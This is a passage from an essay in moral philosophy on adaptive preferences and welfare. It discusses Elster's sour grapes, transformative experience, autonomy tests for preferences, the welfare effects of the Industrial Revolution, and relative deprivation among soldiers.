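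If experts could supply the informed preference, the preference-satisfaction view would differ from a list of objective goods only in its vocabulary.

But this restriction is hard to apply before the move, because the labourer hasn't lived in the city and so has no informed preference about it. Suppose a survey finds that four out of five farm workers who moved came to like the city. He would be foolish to ignore that evidence, but it is a forecast of a preference he doesn't have yet, and he may be the one in five who doesn't like it there. An official who acts on the survey against his wishes is relying on other people's informed preferences.

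Elster suggests that society could get round this with a systematic policy of experimentation, which would let people learn about new alternatives "without definite commitment". The labourer might spend a year in the city with a place kept for him on the farm. He would then know something about both lives, and his preference between them would be his own.

Elster imagines taking this further, with children who spend every second year in the countryside. They would choose between town and country with better information than anyone does now, but he thinks they would have "less substance as persons". He credits the thought to the philosopher Bernard Williams, who held that a person's character consists largely of the projects and attachments he is committed to. A child who moved every year would find it hard to keep a friend or see a project through. So Elster allows that the need for knowledge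 may sometimes give way to the need for character, but he doesn't say how to weigh them.

This is a bigger concession than it looks. The children might end up with informed, stable and fully satisfied preferences, and then their lack of substance would not count as a loss of preference satisfaction. If it is still a loss, something other than preferences matters to how well their lives go, or at least to how a society ought to bring them up.

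It is also doubtful whether the experiment would give people all the information they need. Some of what is good about country life, such as knowing one's neighbours for forty years, comes only to people who stay. In a trial year, the labourer could sample the work and the food fairly well, but not the life of someone who never considered leaving. David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised related difficulties in the 1990s for theories on which a person's good is whatever she would want if fully informed. A single person may be unable to understand, from the inside, all the lives she would have to compare.

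### People who have tried both

When Elster speaks of knowing both sides of the question, he echoes John Stuart Mill. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill argued that to tell which of two pleasures is more valuable, we should consult people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of these competent judges prefer one, it is the more valuable pleasure. If they disagree, the majority decides. A fool may think his own life better than Socrates's, but he is not a competent judge because he has experienced only one of the two.

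Mill differs greatly from Elster in letting his judges settle the matter for everyone. Suppose a thousand labourers have lived in both the country and the city, and nine hundred prefer the city. If we extend Mill's method from pleasures to whole ways of life, the city is better, and the other hundred are outvoted. For Elster, each of the hundred has an informed preference of his own, and the majority is not entitled to replace it. Any of the hundred could well see the majority as a superior body deciding what is good for him.

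Mill also required his judges to be capable of enjoying both things, not just to have tried them. He admitted that many people who love the higher pleasures in their youth later turn to lower ones, and explained that a taste for the higher kind dies easily if a person's work and company don't exercise it. Such people choose the lower pleasures because they can no longer enjoy anything else, so Mill did not count their choice as evidence.

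The labourer might fail this requirement. After ten years in the city, he goes back for a weekend and finds the village dull. He may now judge village life more accurately, or he may have lost the ability to enjoy it, and he would be bored either way. Mill needs to know which it is before he can say whether the man is competent. But people will be inclined to answer according to whether they already prefer the city or the country.

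Memory may not help much either. Crockett (2026), in *Transformative Experience*, a survey for cognitive scientists, lists it as an open question whether people who go through a profound change lose access to what their earlier experiences were like, a possibility Olivia Bailey raised in 2023. If they do, the labourer cannot compare the two lives even though he has lived both, because he remembers that he worked on the farm but not what it was like.

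### When the experience changes the judge

The philosopher L. A. Paul, who has studied choices of this kind, begins with an easy one. A traveller in Thailand can have pineapple for breakfast, which she knows and likes, or durian, which she has never tasted. She can't yet know which taste she prefers, and people who have tried durian disagree strongly about it. Tasting it would be what Paul calls an epistemic transformation, in which someone learns what an experience is like by having it. Mill's method works well here, because after breakfast the traveller is the same person and knows one more fact.

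Other experiences also change what a person cares about. Paul, in *Becoming a Vampire* (2014), imagines that all your friends have become vampires and urge you to join them. They drink only animal blood, so the choice doesn't involve murder. They say that life has a meaning it never had before and that they wouldn't go back even if they could, but that a mere human can't understand why. Although they have tried both lives, Paul thinks it would be suspect to rely on their word alone, because "their preferences are the ones vampires have, not the ones humans have".

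Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, makes the point with a harsher example, the frontal lobotomy. Everyone who has had one seems content afterwards, and an expert could truthfully predict that you would be too, but this is no reason to have one. If an experience causes a person to be glad he had it, his gladness is not independent evidence that it was right for him.

The lobotomy is an extreme case because it damages the ability to compare, whereas a vampire or a factory worker can still think clearly. The example shows that approval afterwards isn't enough, but not that the labourer's approval is worthless. It also exposes a gap in Elster's test, because lobotomies and vampire bites can't be reversed, so the new preference lasts, as it does when somebody learns. The vampires have learned what their new senses are like, but the same bite also gave them a vampire's wants. A change that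 involves learning can therefore have other causes too, and what the vampires have learned can't justify the standards they now apply.

This suggests that it is better to ask whether the labourer still judges by the things he used to care about than whether his preference would survive a return to the farm. Perhaps he always wanted company and a decent wage, and found more of both in the city than he had expected. Then he is like the traveller with the durian, and his earlier self was wrong by its own standards. But he stayed on the farm partly because he liked being his own master. If he has found that a skilled machinist gets left alone more than a tenant farmer does, he has learned something that his earlier self would have wanted to know. If he has stopped caring who gives him orders, his later self is applying a different standard rather than correcting the earlier one, and we can't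 work out which standard to use from his experience of both lives, however much he has. Crockett includes moving to a new country among experiences that can change people this deeply. Moving to a city in the same country would often change a person less, though it might not for a man who had never left his village.

### Replies to Paul

Several philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little we can know in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* entry reports Elizabeth Harman's argument that someone who has helped to raise a much younger sibling, or watched a close friend become a parent, has some evidence of what being a parent is like. A labourer who had spent a few winters working in town would have similar evidence about city life. Paul replies that someone with enough of this experience no longer faces a transformative choice, because the transformation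 has already happened. This reply preserves Paul's definition, but it may mean that fewer real choices fit it.

Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa propose a different reply. In their example, everybody who has looked into a mystery box is glad they did, although nobody can describe what it was like. Looking seems perfectly rational, which shows that one can know an experience is good without knowing what it is like. The survey of farm workers could provide the same kind of evidence. But the argument works only if looking into the box doesn't change people's standards, because everyone would also be pleased afterward if it had the effect of a lobotomy.

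Richard Pettigrew accepts that a person's standards change. His method gives weights to the person's past, present and future selves and combines their values, taking into account the probability of each possible future self. Suppose, on a scale common to all the labourer's selves, that he rates farm life at 6 and would still do so if he stayed. He now rates city life at 3, but if he moves, there is a four in five chance that he will come to rate it at 8 and a one in five chance that he will rate it at 2. His future self's expected rating of the city is then 6.8, so if only the future self counts, he should go. If his present and future selves count equally, the city gets 4.9 against the farm's 6, and he should stay. He should also stay under any other weighting that gives his present self more than a little over a fifth of the weight.

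So the calculation makes the disagreement precise but doesn't resolve it, because the result depends on the weights, and the labourer's two selves may also disagree about those. The calculation also needs a common scale for the different selves, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes attempts to construct one as an open question. Paul adds that Pettigrew's method treats a person's future selves too much like other people, whose interests one balances against one's own.

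Some doubt that there is a special problem here. In *Transformative Choices*, Ruth Chang distinguishes choices that lead to a transforming event, such as becoming a parent, from choices that transform a person through the act of choosing. She argues that the first kind, which includes Paul's examples, poses no difficulty for standard theories of rational choice. She may be right about the labourer's own deliberation, since people often decide sensibly without knowing how their tastes will change. But an economist who has to say afterwards whether the transfer left him better off faces a different task, because his earlier and later selves still disagree even after the uncertainty has gone.

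Paul proposes that a person should decide by asking whether she wants to discover who she would become. She applies this to people who choose not to have children. Paul rejects the paternalistic idea that they have failed to see what is best for them, though she allows that they might have been happier as parents. They know that they could become different people with different concerns, and they prefer to stay as they are. The labourer could turn down the city for the same reason, even if he believed the survey. His earlier self would then make the choice, but that self's preferences would not determine what counts as his welfare.

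Philosophers still disagree about how strong a claim people have to make such choices for themselves. In 2023 Farbod Akhlaghi proposed that people have a "right to revelatory autonomy", so others may interfere in someone's transformative choice only when something outweighs that right. *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* (2025) challenges every part of his account, objecting among other things that it does no better than its rivals on what outsiders can know. The same problem arises for the labourer. To interfere for his own good, the authorities would need to know that he would come to like the city, and also why, because the same contentment could come from learning, habit or a change in what he cares about. They would need to know much less to offer Elster's trial year. They could pay the labourer's fare both ways, keep his place on the farm open, and let him decide, though by the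 end of the year he may be judging by standards he didn't have when he left.

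## The fox, the grapes and the prisoner who wants to be a guard

Elster treated habituation and resignation together when he discussed the labourer. Resignation is the subject of the fable that gave his essay its title. A fox sees grapes high on a vine, can't reach them, and walks away saying they are sour. On the preference-satisfaction view, a fence around the vine would not make this fox worse off, since he no longer wants the grapes. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, and Elster thinks this makes it hard to defend the fence by pointing to what the fox prefers.

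### How a preference adapts

Wanting many things one can't have is painful. A person can end the pain by getting them or by ceasing to want them. If she can't get them, a drive may change her wants without her deciding or wishing to change them. Elster compares this to what the psychologist Leon Festinger called the reduction of cognitive dissonance, in which people who hold conflicting attitudes adjust one until the discomfort goes away. She notices only that the thing no longer appeals to her, and she may well attribute this to faults in the thing itself.

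When people's preferences adjust to what they can get, nobody directs the change, so it tends to go too far. Elster, following the historian Paul Veyne, expects it to leave people meeker than their situation requires. It also usually makes unavailable things look worse rather than available ones better.

The fable is an imperfect example of adaptive preferences, though. A fox who says that the grapes are sour has a belief about the grapes, probably a false one. Elster would call this wishful thinking or rationalisation, which changes how someone sees the situation, not how he values it. To have an adaptive preference, the fox would have to know that the grapes were sweet and no longer care for sweet things. Elster's clearer example is a man who doesn't get a promotion he had coveted. He is misperceiving the situation if he tells himself that his superiors are afraid of his ability, but his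 preferences have changed if he decides that the top job isn't worth having.

This difference matters for the informed-preference view, which *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* supports. If someone told the fox that the grapes are sweet, he would want them again, but the man may already know everything about the top job.

### Restrictions people choose and wants that others plant

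Precommitment, or self-binding, can look like adaptation from the outside. Some couples marry to stop themselves from leaving each other on a whim. Years later, each wants the partner they have, and they have few other options. But they chose the restriction because they already wanted to stay together, whereas the fox stopped wanting the grapes because he couldn't reach them. Elster adds that other couples refuse to marry to be sure their love isn't an adaptation to being stuck with each other. He doesn't think a couple can have both this assurance and the assurance that they won't leave on a whim. Both processes can also occur in the same couple, since people who married for love may still be in love only because they married.

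Other people can also shape someone's wants on purpose. Suppose a mine owner pays a preacher to tell the miners that poverty is a blessing, and they come to believe it and want no more than they have. The owner has manipulated them. Had they reached the same state by themselves, because they couldn't bear to go on wanting more, they would have adapted. The political theorist Steven Lukes called it the supreme exercise of power to get others to have the desires one wants them to have. Elster doubts that rulers can often do this deliberately. Contented subjects are useful to a ruler, but he thinks they are content because constant frustration would be intolerable to them. He says the oppressed may invent an ideology that justifies their oppression, even though they didn't invent the oppression itself.

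### Character planning

A person can also notice that he is frustrated, understand why, and set out to change what he wants. Elster calls this character planning, and the Stoics, the Buddhists and Spinoza recommended some version of it. He imagines a man in an imperfect marriage who could dwell on the faults of the women who turned him down or learn to appreciate his wife's good points. Adaptation usually takes the first form and character planning the second.

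Suppose the man rates the marriage he had hoped for at 10 on a cardinal scale and his actual marriage at 4. If he comes to value the other marriage less, until he rates it at 4 too, his frustration ends but his welfare stays at 4. If he learns to appreciate his wife until he rates his own marriage at 10, his frustration also ends, and his welfare rises to 10. Someone who uses only ordinal utility can't tell these outcomes apart, because in both he ends up indifferent between the two marriages.

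Elster doesn't think the planner should try to get rid of all frustration. He thinks the Buddhist view that frustration is nothing but misery is bad psychology, and he agrees with Leibniz that some restlessness is essential to happiness. A sensible planner would therefore keep wanting slightly more than he can get, whereas adaptation is more likely to leave him wanting exactly what he has, or less.

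Counteradaptive preferences make it easier to see that drives and plans are different, because nobody would choose to want whatever they lack. Elster gives a numerical version of an example from von Weizsäcker, in which a man obsessed with novelty always cares most about the good he has less of. Call the goods bread and wine:

| | Bread | Wine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ½ | 1½ | 2 |
| After one exchange | ¾ | ½ | 1¼ |
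| After two | ¼ | ¾ | 1 |
| After three | ⅜ | ¼ | ⅝ |

Someone who most wants whatever he has least of will welcome each exchange that gives him more of it, even though the exchanges will leave him with almost nothing. Curing him of this taste would make him both more autonomous and better off. The fox might become more autonomous but worse off if he were cured, because he would want the grapes again. Elster therefore thinks adaptive preferences are the harder problem for ethics.

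### Freedom to do otherwise

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that freedom can't just be the ability to do what one wants. If it were, a ruler could free people by conditioning them to stop wanting whatever he refused them. Elster agrees that conditioning doesn't make people free, and thinks the same of wants that adapt without a person's awareness. But he believes a Stoic who has trained himself to want only what he can get does have a kind of freedom. Elster defines a free man as one who is free to do everything he autonomously wants to do.

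To use this definition, one has to know which wants are autonomous. Elster has no general criterion, but he treats the freedom to do otherwise as partial evidence of autonomy. Suppose a woman wants to go to church, is free to go, and knows that she is also free to stay at home. Then her wish to go is not an adaptation to necessity, though it could still come from what Elster calls "disreputable psychic mechanisms", such as a fear of what the neighbours will think.

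When someone has to do what she wants to do, there can still be weaker evidence that the want is her own. If a woman has to go to church but wants many other things that the authorities forbid, her wants clearly don't shrink to fit her options in general, so her wish to go to church may well be her own too. Elster draws the odd-sounding conclusion that, other things being equal, the more things a person wants to do but is not free to do, the more likely she is to be free.

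These ideas don't apply neatly to welfare. People are always free not to consume a basket of goods, so we can infer little from that freedom about why they want the goods. Elster suggests looking at how many options people have and how far their wants go beyond them. We should be suspicious if someone has few options and the best of them is also the best thing she can imagine.

Timing is a further difficulty. Suppose the woman grew up when church attendance was compulsory, and the government abolished the law last month. She is free to stay at home now, but she may have formed her preference when she wasn't. At the end of the essay, Elster cites Aristotle's view that before blaming someone, we need to know whether he had a choice earlier as well as whether he has one now. The same surely applies to wants. If adaptive preferences fade once people have other options, her churchgoing in ten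 years will be better evidence than her churchgoing this month.

### The prisoner and the guard

Elster also proposes, "quite tentatively", a condition of autonomy that depends only on rankings, because we can seldom observe directly how a want came about. Suppose a person has ranking R₁ when facing one set of options, S₁, and ranking R₂ when facing another, S₂. She must not strictly prefer x to y in R₁ and y to x in R₂, for any pair x and y, including things she can no longer get.

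The condition allows a preference to weaken into indifference and indifference to turn into a preference. The fox may stop caring about grapes, and he may stop distinguishing between kinds of grape he will never taste. But if he used to prefer raspberries to strawberries, giving up on grapes shouldn't make him prefer strawberries.

In Elster's main example, a man ranks three lives, first as a free civilian and then as an inmate of a concentration camp:

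| Lives open to him | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian, prisoner or guard | Civilian | Prisoner | Guard |
| Prisoner or guard | Guard | Civilian | Prisoner |

The prisoner violates the condition twice. As a civilian, he preferred being a prisoner to being a guard, presumably because he would rather suffer cruelty than inflict it, but now he prefers being a guard. He also preferred being a civilian to being a guard, but now he would rather be a guard than go free. He still prefers being a civilian to being a prisoner.

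In both rankings, the man's favourite of the three lives is one he could have. Elster doesn't see this as a bad sign in itself, but the reversal makes him suspicious. Losing the chance to be a civilian gives a man some reason to stop dwelling on civilian life and to look for whatever good there is in what remains, but no reason to rank the guard's life above the civilian's. If he had instead become indifferent between being a civilian and being a prisoner, and still preferred both to being a guard, Elster would see "a truly Stoic mastery of self".

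The condition looks less secure once we consider learning. The labourer who learned that he likes the city has strictly reversed his ranking, and Elster wants us to respect the change. Part of the prisoner's change could also be learning. Perhaps he didn't know how bad a prisoner's life was, and would otherwise have ranked it last from the start. It's much harder to say what he could have learned in a camp that would make him rank a guard's life above freedom. So we have to rule out learning before we apply the condition, perhaps by checking whether the old ranking returns when the old options do. But ruling out learning is most of what we need to do to decide whether to respect the change, so the condition adds little.

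People can also reverse a ranking because the things they rank have changed. Elster observes that modernisation changes how old occupations rank in prestige, rather than just adding new ones between them, and he treats this as another violation. But a blacksmith does different work once most people drive cars, so someone who now ranks blacksmiths below carpenters may be judging a different job by the same standards.

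Some people who planned their characters also fail the condition. Suppose the husband in the imperfect marriage succeeds so well that he comes to love his wife more than any of the women who rejected him. He used to rank one of those women above her, so this is a strict reversal. By Elster's condition, he should have stopped at indifference, which seems harsh.

A preference can also meet the condition and still be adaptive. If the fox simply stops caring whether he eats grapes, the condition permits his move from preference to indifference, even though it came about through the unconscious process that worries Elster. The condition is also purely ordinal, so the strength of a preference doesn't matter. A man whose longing for freedom dwindles to almost nothing will pass as long as a trace remains, while someone who mildly preferred tea and now mildly prefers coffee may fail. Finding a reversal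 also requires two rankings. Someone born in the camp has only ever had one set of options, so there is no earlier ranking to compare with her present one, though her wants may have adapted more thoroughly than anyone's.

### Influences that have to stay hidden

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees with Elster that adaptation damages autonomy but thinks Elster never explains why. In the 1983 book, Elster treats autonomy as "a mere residual", meaning what remains once we remove the desires that bad processes produced. Colburn considers this circular, because we can't say which processes are bad until we have some idea of what is wrong with them.

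Colburn also finds three accounts in Elster of what separates adaptation from character planning, and rejects them all. The first is that adaptation is purely causal, but a Stoic's training has causes too. The second is that adaptation happens unconsciously, but so does getting hungry, and the resulting desire to eat doesn't threaten anyone's autonomy. The third is that drives shape adaptive preferences, whereas a planner's desires about his own desires shape planned ones. Colburn answers this with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, and wishes she were less disobedient. This wish may unconsciously suppress her reluctance. It is a desire about her desires, but she isn't planning anything, and the wish may itself be an adaptation to a society that has little room for independent women.

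Colburn proposes that an autonomous person decides for herself what is valuable and lives by that decision. She need not have thought hard about her values, provided she would endorse them if she did. Her values must also be free of covert influence, which is influence that explains her commitment to them only while she is unaware of it. Colburn borrows an example from Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience comes out wanting ice cream. They will say they want it because it's delicious. If someone tells them about the frames, they may find their own reasons for wanting it, or they may come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the frames no longer explain a preference they sincerely regard as their own.

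The fox is in the same position. He says he doesn't want the grapes because they are sour, while an onlooker would say it's because he can't reach them. If he accepted the onlooker's explanation, he couldn't go on giving his own.

This seems a better account than Elster's condition, because it concerns how a preference arose and not the pattern it leaves behind. The two give different results in several cases:

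| Case | No strict reversal? | No covert influence? |
|---|---|---|
| A prisoner comes to want to be a guard through a process that has to stay hidden from him | Fails | Fails |
| A prisoner deliberately trains himself to want to be a guard | Fails | Passes |
| The fox stops caring about grapes through a process that has to stay hidden from him | Passes | Fails |
| The labourer learns that he likes the city | Fails | Passes |

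Colburn's test does better in the last two cases, though the prisoner who trains himself is more awkward for it. The philosopher David Zimmerman worries about what he calls self-abnegation, in which people consciously get rid of desires because their options have shrunk dramatically. The prisoner hides nothing from himself, but few would call the result a success for self-government. Colburn claims only that planning can support autonomy, not that it always does, and leaves open whether the absence of covert influence is enough for independence.

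The test is also hard to apply, because an observer must know the real reason for a person's preference when she doesn't know it herself. An observer who says that a woman turned against a career only because she couldn't have one may be right, or may just find her opinion surprising.

### Coherence

An observer who can't reconstruct how a preference formed might do better to look for signs of its history in what the person prefers now. Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, argues that character planning, unlike sour grapes, leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences. As Colburn summarises him, someone with sour grapes changes his preference about a particular thing without reconsidering his view of things of that type, while a planner can also adjust the reasons behind his ranking.

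The man who didn't get the promotion now says the top job isn't worth having, but he still admires people with money and influence, and would be delighted if his daughter got such a job. His view of this job doesn't fit with his other values. A planner would have come to care less about money and influence in general, and would rank the job lower for that reason.

Zimmerman objects that Bovens is wrong to focus on the content of the preferences and so misses important kinds of adaptation. For example, the man's disappointment might unconsciously turn him against money and influence altogether. He would then be perfectly coherent, even though he had adapted more completely than before. Incoherence is therefore good evidence of sour grapes, but coherence is only weak evidence against it, especially in someone who has had decades to bring his other opinions into line.

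### When adapting is reasonable

Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* takes up the philosopher Donald Bruckner's defence of adaptive preferences. Bruckner thinks Elster should focus on whether a person could autonomously keep a preference, even if she didn't acquire it autonomously. For him, an adaptive preference is rational if she would endorse it after examining it.

Breakey uses an example to show that a bad origin need not discredit a preference. Amy's parents hoped to get rich from her talent for tennis and forced her to practise relentlessly as a child. She is now an adult, free of them, and she loves the game. Forbidding her to play would harm her, however badly her parents behaved.

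Amy is a persuasive case partly because she can now do other things. Friedman's obedient wife would also endorse her preferences on reflection, since obedience is one of the standards she would use. The prisoner might too, if the camp has changed what he admires as well as what he wants. Bruckner acknowledges that not all reflection is adequate, and that requiring full information about the alternatives would be too demanding. But until someone specifies a requirement between these two, a person whose standards have adapted will tend to approve of her other adaptations.

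Breakey goes further than Bruckner and argues that one kind of adaptation is wise. In "Hellenistic adaptation", a person loses a desire because having it was not making her happy, given what she could realistically get. The name comes from the Stoics and Epicureans, who saw that unfulfillable desires cause anxiety and then disappointment, and conflict with other desires that one could have satisfied. Such desires also give other people power over us, and Epictetus warned that whoever can grant or withhold what you want is your master.

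A person can deliberately shape what he wants without a philosophical regime, for example by burning an old lover's photographs or telling himself to grow up. Breakey sees no reason to deny him the autonomy that Elster grants the Stoic, and even includes people who get over a desire without ever thinking about it. This may be compatible with Colburn's view, though it appears to contradict it, because an unconscious explanation doesn't have to stay hidden. If a friend tells the man that he got over his lover because it was hopeless, he can agree and stay over her.

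For Breakey, the fox is irrational because he concludes that the grapes are bad and nobody should want them, rather than just that he would be happier if he stopped wanting them. Similarly, a woman in a society that bars women from most jobs may reasonably stop wanting a career, but it doesn't follow that careers are wrong for women, including her daughters.

Breakey also separates adaptation from learned helplessness, in which people still want something but have found that nothing they do will get it. A survey that recorded them as satisfied would be mistaken. Breakey suggests that when people can't adapt and become helpless instead, what they lack may be a real human need, perhaps some control over their lives. By contrast, people don't suffer much from giving up a childhood wish to fly.

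This is a good defence of people who adapt, but a weaker defence of using their preferences to judge the situation they adapted to. The fox may be wise to forget the grapes once there is a fence around them, but the fence still left him worse off, because without it he would have had the grapes. Breakey also accepts that a preference that makes sense only in someone's present circumstances should count when others need her consent, but that it gives little guidance on which opportunities other people should have.

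### Does the origin matter to welfare?

Much of this debate is about whether adaptive preferences are rational or autonomous, which is not obviously the same as whether satisfying them is good for people. Amy's love of tennis, for example, may have a terrible history and still be one of the best things in her life. Costella says in *A Choice Pump Argument for Adaptive Preferences* that most philosophers have confused the rationality of these preferences with their contribution to well-being.

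Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that if the usual examples are troubling, it can't be because the preferences are adaptive. The prisoner fits this quite well, since wanting to be a camp guard would be just as bad in a civilian who had always wanted it. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* replies that some adaptive preferences do involve a characteristic mistake, in which people keep giving the same reasons but change what they mean by them. A man might say that he always wanted a job with responsibility, then decide after losing a promotion that "responsibility" really means keeping his desk tidy.

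The preference-satisfaction view has a more basic difficulty, which the philosopher Xiang Yu calls the problem of prudential neutrality. Someone could give the fox grapes, or replace his desire for them with an equally strong desire for something he can reach, such as blackberries, and satisfy that. Because the view measures well-being by satisfied desires, it seems to rate the two equally. Yu thinks its defenders can solve the problem by appealing to hidden desires.

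The fox may well still want the grapes. Breakey thinks that in many of Elster's examples people never really stop wanting the thing they can't have. They work up a dislike of it and habitually think about its defects, but if it becomes available, they drop the dislike and admit that they wanted it all along. This would explain why such preferences reverse so easily. If it's true of the fox, then being kept from the grapes does frustrate him, and an economist could count the loss without any theory of autonomy. The case is harder if the fox has truly lost the desire.

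*Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) offers another way to handle that case. It discusses how to judge policies that change people's preferences on a large scale. When the change is small, one can check which preference fits the person's other attitudes. If a man always takes cake in the cafeteria but regrets it whenever he is training for a marathon, a preference for fruit fits better. A large change alters the other attitudes too, so they no longer provide a fixed basis for comparison. The article therefore treats preferences as evidence about welfare, not as what welfare consists of. It also accepts that preferences may be too vague to settle a question, and combines them with other kinds of evidence.

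If preferences are evidence, their origin matters. The fox's low opinion of the grapes is almost no evidence of whether they would be good for him, since he would have formed it however they tasted. The labourer who tried the city and liked the company gives us much better evidence, because he would probably have said something else if the company had been bad. This distinction doesn't require a definition of autonomy. It also explains why the condition about reversals fails in cases of learning, since a reversal matters only if the person would have changed her mind whatever the options were really like.

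The difficulty is that someone has to supply the other evidence, and the person concerned may not agree with it. Happiness is not a safe substitute either. A fox who has forgotten the grapes would probably report more satisfaction in a survey than one who is still jumping for them. *Happiness, Higher Wants, and Policy Evaluation* (Berggren, 2026) presents a formal model in which people who pursue higher standards also judge their lives by those standards, so each improvement satisfies them only briefly. Their lives may be better but less happy. Berggren recommends that governments supplement satisfaction surveys with measures of changing expectations, meaning and personal growth.

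## Whether the Industrial Revolution made people better off

Elster's main historical example of people who may have gained something and become less content is Britain between 1750 and 1850. Historians have long argued about whether the Industrial Revolution was good for the people who lived through it. Elster thinks they have sometimes confused the question of whether the population became better or worse off with the question of whether the country could have industrialised less harshly. He discusses only the first question.

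Historians usually answer this question with figures for real wages, deaths, illness and employment. Elster agrees that these matter, but anyone who measures welfare by preferences also needs to know what people wanted. If wages rose by a fifth while the income people hoped for doubled, one historian could call them worse off because they fell further short of their hopes, while another could call them better off because they could satisfy more wants than before. Friedrich Engels wrote in the 1840s that working people's old life was "cosily romantic" but "not worthy of human beings". He welcomed the Industrial Revolution, even if it had lowered material living standards, because it had roused workers from their apathy and so raised their dignity.

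### The model

Elster compares three states of society. State x is pre-industrial, y is industrial, and z is a more fully industrial society in which more people share the benefits, or everyone gets more of them. On some objective measure, such as income, everybody does better in y than in x, and better still in z. People's preferences also change between x and y. Elster states his assumptions without numbers, but some figures for everyone's total utility make them easier to follow:

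| | Life in x | Life in y | Life in z |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the earlier, pre-industrial preferences | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| By the later, industrial preferences | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Before industrialisation, people live in x and prefer it to y and z, although they would have more money in either. Afterwards they live in y and prefer it to x, but would like z even more.

An ordinal utilitarian can use only the order within each row. He also needs a rule, such as majority voting, for combining individual rankings into a social one. The rule selects x under the earlier preferences but ranks y above x under the later ones. He has no reason to use one row instead of the other, so he can't say whether industrialisation was an improvement.

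He could declare x and y equally good because the rows disagree, but Elster would regard this as an evasion. Elster compares it to applying the Pareto principle so that society is "indifferent" between two states whenever one person prefers the first and someone else the second. This formally ranks everything but gives almost no help in deciding what to do. Elster thinks that when a theory of justice ranks two options equally, we should learn something about the options, not just that the theorist has run out of information.

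A cardinal utilitarian can compare utilities across the two rows. People with pre-industrial preferences had a utility of 10 in x, and people with industrial preferences have 6 in y, so industrialisation lowered total welfare. The people in y still don't want to go back, because x would now give them only 3. Elster imagines them saying that they were "happier before we got these fancy new things" but would be miserable without them now. He finds this story quite plausible.

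The cardinal utilitarian's advice should depend on the date. In 1750, he would advise against building the factories. In 1850, he would advise returning to village life only if the old wants returned too. Otherwise, he should recommend moving on to z, which gives 9. People with the earlier preferences would get 8 from life in y, so if someone could give the factory workers their grandparents' wants and change nothing else, total welfare would rise from 6 to 8.

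### Why Elster rejects the cardinal verdict

Elster accepts the arithmetic but rejects the preference for x. On his account, people in x were content because their wants had adapted to a world that offered them little. People in y have begun to want things they can't yet have. He calls this change a release from adaptive preferences, and it makes them both more frustrated and more autonomous. The cardinal utilitarian counts the frustration but has no way to count the autonomy. On an imaginary pleasure meter, a resigned person may get the same reading as someone who has what she autonomously wants, but Elster thinks we should still distinguish between them.

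Elster says we don't want governments to solve social problems with "vast doses of tranquillisers", and he thinks it is no better for people to tranquillise themselves by losing their wants. He also borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick about the Coase theorem. The theorem holds that people who can bargain without cost will reach an efficient solution to a dispute, whoever has the legal right. If sedating a factory's neighbours costs less than quietening its machines, the efficient solution might be for the neighbours to take the pills. Elster says we know a theory is bad if it implies that they should.

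Elster's conclusion is weaker than his tone suggests. He claims only that the smallest loss of welfare can't always matter more than the largest gain in autonomy. Many would agree that the gain in autonomy was worth the loss if life in y gave people 9.9 instead of 6, but far fewer would if it gave them 1. Elster doesn't say how much welfare a given gain in autonomy is worth, so even someone who accepts his principle could think that a fall from 10 to 6 was too much. Whether anyone may impose such a change on contented people is a separate question.

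Elster thinks that happiness requires some unmet wants. A utilitarian could agree and plan for whatever amount of frustration makes people happiest, but Elster argues that even more may be worth having if people can't become autonomous without it. He doesn't think that the best life consists in pursuing ever more goods, because the pursuit eventually stops freeing people from adaptive preferences and enslaves them to addictive ones. He is confident that early industrial Britain had not reached this point, but he doesn't say how we would recognise it.

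### Soldiers with good chances of promotion

Elster sees the same problem in a famous finding about the United States Army in the Second World War, from the surveys behind *The American Soldier* (1949) by Stouffer, Suchman and colleagues. As he summarises it, soldiers were more frustrated about promotion in the services where they had better chances of it. *Samuel Stouffer and Relative Deprivation* (Pettigrew 2015) gives the best-known comparison, in which the military police were more satisfied with slow promotions than airmen were with rapid ones.

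The survey measured frustration over promotion only indirectly. According to Harvard Magazine's *Samuel Stouffer* (2019), soldiers were asked whether they thought a soldier with ability had a good chance of promotion in the army. Airmen were more pessimistic than military police, and better-educated soldiers were more pessimistic than less educated ones, although the army was more likely to promote the airmen and the better educated. But a man can think his chances are poor without minding, or think they are good and be furious that the army has passed him over. The survey also compared different men in different branches, rather than tracking whether the same man's wants grew as his prospects improved, and the airmen may have been more ambitious before they joined.

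Robert Merton thought the finding arose because frequent promotion gave soldiers excessive hopes, so more of them felt frustrated when they weren't promoted. Samuel Stouffer, who directed the surveys, explained it by "relative deprivation", the idea that people judge their situation by comparing it with that of some relevant group. In Pettigrew's account, military policemen compared themselves with other military policemen and not with airmen, whom they rarely met. A policeman still waiting for promotion had many colleagues who were also waiting, while an airman still waiting saw many colleagues who had been promoted. Pettigrew notes that Stouffer devised this explanation after seeing the results, so those results can't also test it. However, a later analysis that pooled many studies found that relative deprivation predicts a wide range of outcomes, provided that researchers measure individual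 people's resentment.

The French sociologist Raymond Boudon suggested that the frustration could arise even among people with accurate expectations. Berger and Diekmann (2015), in *The Logic of Relative Frustration*, illustrate his model with six people who must each decide whether to compete for promotion. Anyone who stays out gets 6.5, a successful competitor gets 9, and an unsuccessful one gets 5. If there is one post, the rational strategy is for each person to compete with a probability of 43%, and on average about 26% of the group will compete and lose. If there are two posts, competing is more attractive, so the probability rises to 89% and about 56% of the group will lose. Doubling the number of posts more than doubles the number of disappointed people, although all of them knew the odds.

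Average welfare doesn't rise in this example either. With one or two posts, people join the competition until competing is worth no more on average than staying out, so everyone can expect 6.5. Everybody competes only when there are three or more posts, and each extra post then means one fewer loser. An observer could therefore see opportunities improve, frustration spread and average welfare stay the same, even though nobody's wants have changed.

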